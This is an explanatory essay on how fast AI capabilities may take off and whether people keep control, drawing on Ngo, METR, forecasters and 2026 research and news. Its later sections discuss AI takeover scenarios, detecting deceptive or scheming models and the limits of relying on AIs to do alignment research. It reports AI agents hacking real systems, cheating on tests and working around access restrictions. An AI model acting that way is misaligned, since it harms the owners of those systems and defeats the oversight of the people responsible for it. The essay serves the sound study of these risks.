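In a 2022 AXRP interview, Ngo said he expected "a noticeable and significant ramp up" to AGI but found it hard to say whether it would last more than a couple of years. He no longer treated AGI as something a developer either has or lacks. He expected AIs to outperform people first on tasks that take five minutes, then an hour, then perhaps a day, and only later six months or a year, such as long-term research or starting a company. He guessed that each tenfold increase in task length would be about as hard as the one before. He agreed that if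 one developer's AI could plan for a year while its rivals' AIs could plan for only a month or two, that developer's AI might matter far more.

Around the start of 2026, Ngo told the physicist Steve Hsu that for a while he had come to expect faster progress. When GPT-4 and the first reasoning models came out, he began to talk about things becoming "pretty crazy within a decade". He had since come to think that robustness was harder than people had assumed. The head of a company has to act sensibly for months while intelligent people try to cheat the company out of its money, and AIs were not good at this. He expected the length of task that AIs can handle to keep rising gradually over the next 10 or 15 years.

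Hsu asked whether a larger model might suddenly solve the problem. Ngo said this would not surprise him, but he saw no particular reason for it to happen at the next tenfold increase in computing power. He also took a position close to Garfinkel's, comparing people who forecast AGI to someone in 1500 trying to predict the date of the Industrial Revolution without knowing what it would be.

### The length of tasks AI can complete

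METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's pace of research, has measured something very close to what Ngo described in 2022. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

GPT-3, released in 2020, had a time horizon of about nine seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. A year later, using a larger set of tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide because the set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.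 By late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

The increase from nine seconds to 14.5 hours is about 5,800-fold, or 12.5 doublings in under six years. This steady growth fits Ngo's guess that each tenfold step is about equally hard, though developers have taken the later steps somewhat faster.

The trend is much faster than the one he described to Hsu. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, or 125 times as long as an eight-hour day. Going from eight hours to 1,000 would take seven more doublings, or a little over two years at the recent pace and about four at the older one. After ten years of doubling every four months, a one-hour horizon would grow to more than a billion hours, but the measure would stop being meaningful long before then.

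Some of the difference arises because Ngo and METR count different things. METR's tasks have clear instructions and checkable results, and nobody is trying to deceive the model. METR's measure also requires success only half the time, which is a low standard for an employee. When METR required Claude 3.7 Sonnet to succeed 80% of the time, its horizon fell from about an hour to about 15 minutes. Ngo's 10 or 15 years may still prove too long, but METR's software trend alone cannot show that, because he was talking about work that demands much more robustness.

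### Takeoff in the economic statistics

AI has barely affected economic growth so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Both figures are increases in the level of GDP, and they come from investment in AI and rising share prices rather than from work that AI does. By comparison, Christiano's slow takeoff requires the world economy to grow by about 19% a year for four years.

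Flat economic statistics could mean that takeoff is still far away, but Yudkowsky would also expect them shortly before a very fast takeoff, since he predicted in 2021 that GDP would stay on trend until the world ended. He told Ngo that regulation would hold back AI's effect on the economy. He argued that manufacturers already know how to build cheap houses and laboratories can already design a vaccine quickly, but rules prevent people from benefiting more from either. Ngo agreed that such barriers were a huge problem but doubted they were severe enough to produce a fast takeoff, though he admitted he had no strong arguments for this.

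Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, found the point about regulation fair, and it made him expect fewer AIs in everyday use before dangerous ones existed. Events since then partly support him. An AI that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis while adding almost nothing to measured productivity fits Yudkowsky's picture better than one in which the economy visibly transforms first. But companies may need more time to adopt a technology this new, so the growth that Christiano expects could still come before superintelligence.

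The statistics could also miss a takeoff that happens mainly inside AI companies. Ngo suggested to Hsu that as AI becomes more capable, its developers may find it more valuable to use their computing power for research than for serving customers. AI progress might then speed up while most people's lives and most of GDP changed little.

Christiano's essay raised a different difficulty, that a slower takeoff means AI has large effects earlier. When he and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect those effects to come later, counting from the present. Both can be right, because Christiano was counting back from superintelligence. For example, someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 after 15 years of rapid growth expects the economy to change in 2045, while someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 with no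 warning expects no large effects before then.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of takeoff still differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. Christiano predicts the order of two economic milestones, which does not require a date for either. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives about a year after an AI outperforms the best human programmers. That forecast depends heavily on AIs speeding up AI research.

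The economist Ege Erdil doubts that research alone can speed up so much, because research needs experiments and computing power as well as clever researchers. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that AI would be able to do any job a person can do remotely by around 2045. He still expects growth to become extremely fast eventually, but because AIs and robots will take over work throughout the economy.

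For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) said 2047. Those dates are for something like the start of takeoff, and the panel's answers don't include an estimate of how long it would last. Because the question covers every such occupation, the date depends on AI's weakest abilities. AI could take over nearly all AI research, and greatly accelerate it, years before it met that standard.

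## How speed affects whether people stay in control

Ngo conceded in *AGI safety from first principles* that greater intelligence does not by itself give an AI control over anything. By analogy, people today know far more than people did in the stone age, but he doubted that one modern human, sent back with only that knowledge, could take over the world. The visitor could be in only one place at a time, could not send messages quickly, might die in an accident, and would find almost no infrastructure to use.

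Ngo gave two general arguments about whether people would stay in control, and they point in opposite directions. The first, which underlies the "second species argument", is that intelligence brings power through coordination and new technology. The industrial revolution shifted power between countries for similar reasons. If misaligned AIs were much better at coordinating and developing technology than people and aligned AIs combined, they would probably accumulate more resources. The second is that taking over the world is very hard. People in power usually resist when they see their position weakening, and they may find solutions that nobody could think of while the danger was still abstract. But they can resist only if they notice in time, which is less likely in a short takeoff.

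Kokotajlo replied to the stone-age analogy by citing the Spanish conquests. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Each helped to bring down an empire of millions. Max Daniel doubted that these cases showed so much, and the history gives him some support. Cortés fought alongside many thousands of local allies, smallpox killed much of the population, and ships brought him reinforcements. Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war. The conquests are weak evidence about a lone time traveller, who would have none of these advantages, but better evidence about an AI that can copy itself and find human allies, especially if its opponents are divided and slow to understand what they face.

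### Two ways to lose control

Ngo sorted the most convincing disaster scenarios into two kinds. In the kind Christiano described, many AIs gradually gain influence within the existing economy, and no single AI ever seizes the world. Companies hand decisions to AIs to keep up with competitors, and governments and armies come under similar pressure. The AIs mostly behave well while people can still punish or replace them. Eventually so much depends on AIs that people could not recover if many of them failed or acted against their instructions at once, and from then on the AIs have no reason to obey human laws.

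Yudkowsky and Bostrom described a single AI that gains power through technological breakthroughs, largely outside the wider economy. It becomes much better than people at research, invents a technology that nobody else has, and uses it before anyone can respond. Earlier writers suggested that this could be advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology or hacking. Ngo thought it very likely that some future technology would give its sole owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world. Whether one AI could be the sole owner of such a technology depends on how fast AI develops.

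Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its closest rival. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rival is nine and a half years into its own takeoff when the leader reaches superintelligence, so their AIs are probably similar and each can check the other. If takeoff lasts three months, the leader has a superintelligence three months before the rival has even a human-level AGI.

Christiano's scenario doesn't require such a gap. It can unfold over decades, and a slow takeoff gives AIs more time to spread through companies and governments. People also have more time to notice and change course, but each company still has a reason to keep delegating work to AIs. A slow takeoff therefore makes a sudden seizure of power much less likely, but people could still lose control gradually.

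### Whether people can see what an AI is planning

People could shut down an AI that was planning to betray them if they knew about the plan. Ngo discussed three ways of making AIs more transparent: building tools that inspect their internal workings, rewarding them in training for explaining themselves, and designing them to be easier to understand. He suspected that easily understood designs would perform worse than opaque ones. He was more hopeful about inspection, because researchers can read and alter every connection in a neural network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But if AI designs change quickly, tools that work on one generation may be useless on the next, whereas neuroscientists can study the same kind of brain for decades.

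Some inspection tools now work fairly well. A reader replying to *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* pointed out that probes, simple detectors that read a network's internal activity, were very good at spotting deception in models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. The post cautions that the misaligned AIs found so far have been the easy kind, because people can readily verify that they are misaligned. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, also note that current models are often easy to catch because they write out their intentions or take obviously deceptive actions. Methods that catch these models may fail on AIs that outperform people.

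In a September 2026 assessment of cases where Claude had attacked real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic found that the model had never tried to hide evidence of its actions. The incidents of 2026 therefore do not show how well people would do against a more secretive AI. Even without concealment, the assessment came out about six weeks after Anthropic first reported such cases, which would be nearly half the time available to respond in a three-month takeoff.

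### Where developers allow AIs to act

The stone-age visitor has only one body, but a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack enough computers to run thousands of copies of itself. Developers could reduce this danger by keeping an AGI on secure hardware and allowing it only approved actions, such as answering questions. Ngo thought competition made such restrictions unlikely, and expected that almost everyone would instead have an AGI assistant on their phone.

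This forecast about access has partly come true. Hundreds of millions of people now use ChatGPT, many of them on their phones, and many more own a phone that can run these apps. But these assistants do not yet meet Ngo's definition of AGI.

Companies have been more careful with their strongest models than Ngo expected. OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first and slowed or paused other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These limits do not prevent problems that start before release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how a misunderstanding with a testing partner left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. In a fast takeoff, the most capable AIs might stay inside the company that built them throughout, so its internal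 security could matter more than its release policy.

Open-weight models also weaken these limits, because anyone can download and run them, and developers cannot recall them or control their use. Ngo said in 2020 that open-source AI two years behind the leaders might be irrelevant.

How much a gap matters depends on the pace of progress. If the length of task that AIs can complete doubles every four months, a two-year lag means tasks 64 times shorter, and a three-month lag means tasks about 1.7 times shorter:

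$$2^{24/4}=64 \qquad 2^{3/4}\approx 1.7$$

If open models were only three months behind, a company that withheld a dangerous ability would delay its spread by only a few months. But if progress became much faster, AIs released three months apart could differ greatly in power, and Ngo's remark might apply to much shorter gaps.

### Whether people can agree on what to do

Ngo thought political coordination would be much easier if AI passed human level over decades rather than weeks or months, and harder if more companies and governments were involved. He still did not want to rely on it. Countries had failed to deal adequately with global warming, even though it is well documented and worsens gradually, and the danger from AI is harder to infer from what AIs do today. Companies also have strong short-term reasons to ignore that danger.

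Garfinkel objected that governments are often cautious about risky technology. Many countries, for example, have restricted genetically modified crops, and several have given up nuclear power, despite the economic cost. But those governments had years to debate, and a country that gave up nuclear power did not have to fear that a neighbour would use it to gain control of the world.

Ngo also hoped that weaker AIs might misbehave in ways that would clearly be catastrophic if more capable AIs did the same. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reasoned as Ngo had hoped people would, writing that the damage was minimal but that a more capable group of agents that was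 just as misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. He thought pausing had made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently or deceive people well enough for researchers to learn much from them. Now that models could, he thought an extra year or two of study might greatly reduce the risk. Ngo hoped for a slow takeoff for a similar reason, but Amodei wanted to create the extra time deliberately.

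Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly committed to giving evaluators that access, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Companies may need waivers from US antitrust law to coordinate, so they cannot easily do it by themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed regulation but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

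In October, Anthropic disclosed more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. For example, it had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic considered the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier hacking cases, but it briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. The disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

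Governments have done more than one might expect from Ngo's comparison with global warming. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei mentions a White House accord that supports outside evaluators and an incident hotline between the US and China. He now wants laws that limit the speed of AI development and prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

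Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to analyse this fear of rivals. Two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains 1 but causes expected damage $r$ to both. If the damage from two projects adds up and $r$ is 0.75, each developer is better off by 0.25 if it starts, whatever the other does. Both therefore start, and each ends up with $1-1.5=-0.5$, when each would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a promise to hold back will not last without enforcement.

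The answer changes if a second project adds no further danger, for example because such projects either always end in disaster or never do. Suppose $r$ is 1.5. A developer that goes ahead alone gets −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it gets if both hold back. But if its rival is going ahead anyway, it gets −1.5 by holding back and −0.5 by joining in. Each developer would then be willing to stop if it were confident that the other had too. Outside evaluators could provide that confidence, but they would have to detect a violation before the violator gained a decisive lead, and they might have only days to do so in a takeoff of a few weeks.

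### Relying on AIs to do safety research

Ngo thought the most realistic point to plan for was when AIs become much better than people at safety research. He did not think people should plan to align arbitrarily intelligent AIs themselves. They would need to make sure that the AIs doing safety research were aligned and that developers used that research to build the next ones. This makes the human part of the task smaller. It could also help safety research keep up in a fast takeoff, since the same AIs that speed up other AI research could speed up safety work.

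There is now some evidence that AIs can do part of this work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five AIs up to 48 hours to reduce one fault, such as deception or flattery, in a small language model. The AIs proposed training methods, tested them and built on each other's results. They reduced all ten faults studied, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to a test the AIs had never seen.

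Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On the seven faults that people tackled, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the AIs, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and each AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues caught the AIs cheating in 2.4% of the runs they monitored and excluded those runs. The experiment shows that AIs can quickly find ways to improve a safety score that people have chosen, but it does not test whether they can tell if the score measures the right thing.

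Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, think that is the harder part. In the plan they examine, each generation of AIs helps show that the next one is not secretly pursuing its own goals, and people hand over more of the research as the AIs improve. They argue that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if none of the AIs is trying to sabotage the work. Nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster, so researchers must interpret indirect evidence. People often get such questions wrong, and an AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they miss.

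Combining the evidence creates another problem. Imagine ten studies, each of which halves the odds that a new AI is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent studies would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the studies show nothing, the probability is about 5%:

$$0.9\times 0.001+0.1\times 0.5\approx 0.05$$

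AIs with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose a mistaken assumption. In this case, developers might discover it only after deploying a dangerous AI.

A faster takeoff makes such errors harder to catch. If takeoff involves ten generations of AIs, people have an average of six months to check each one if it lasts five years, but only a week if it lasts ten weeks. The order in which abilities arrive also matters. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, warns that AIs might learn to make other AIs more capable well before they can do science more broadly, and that much of the time for safety research could be gone by the time they can. He is more optimistic about safety research that resembles ordinary experimental science, because people have a good record of judging that kind of work.

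Conitzer welcomes help from AIs but calls relying on them completely a "Hail Mary". If people hand over all the alignment research, he argues, building the AI that does it is their last piece of alignment work, and they have to get it right. He doubts they can, because in the past two years leading models have shown several kinds of safety failure that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. People noticed those failures because they were still closely involved. If the process moved fast enough, they might be unable to follow it even if the AIs tried to help. His impression is that the people most enthusiastic about automating alignment research do not feel at all ready for recursive self-improvement today.
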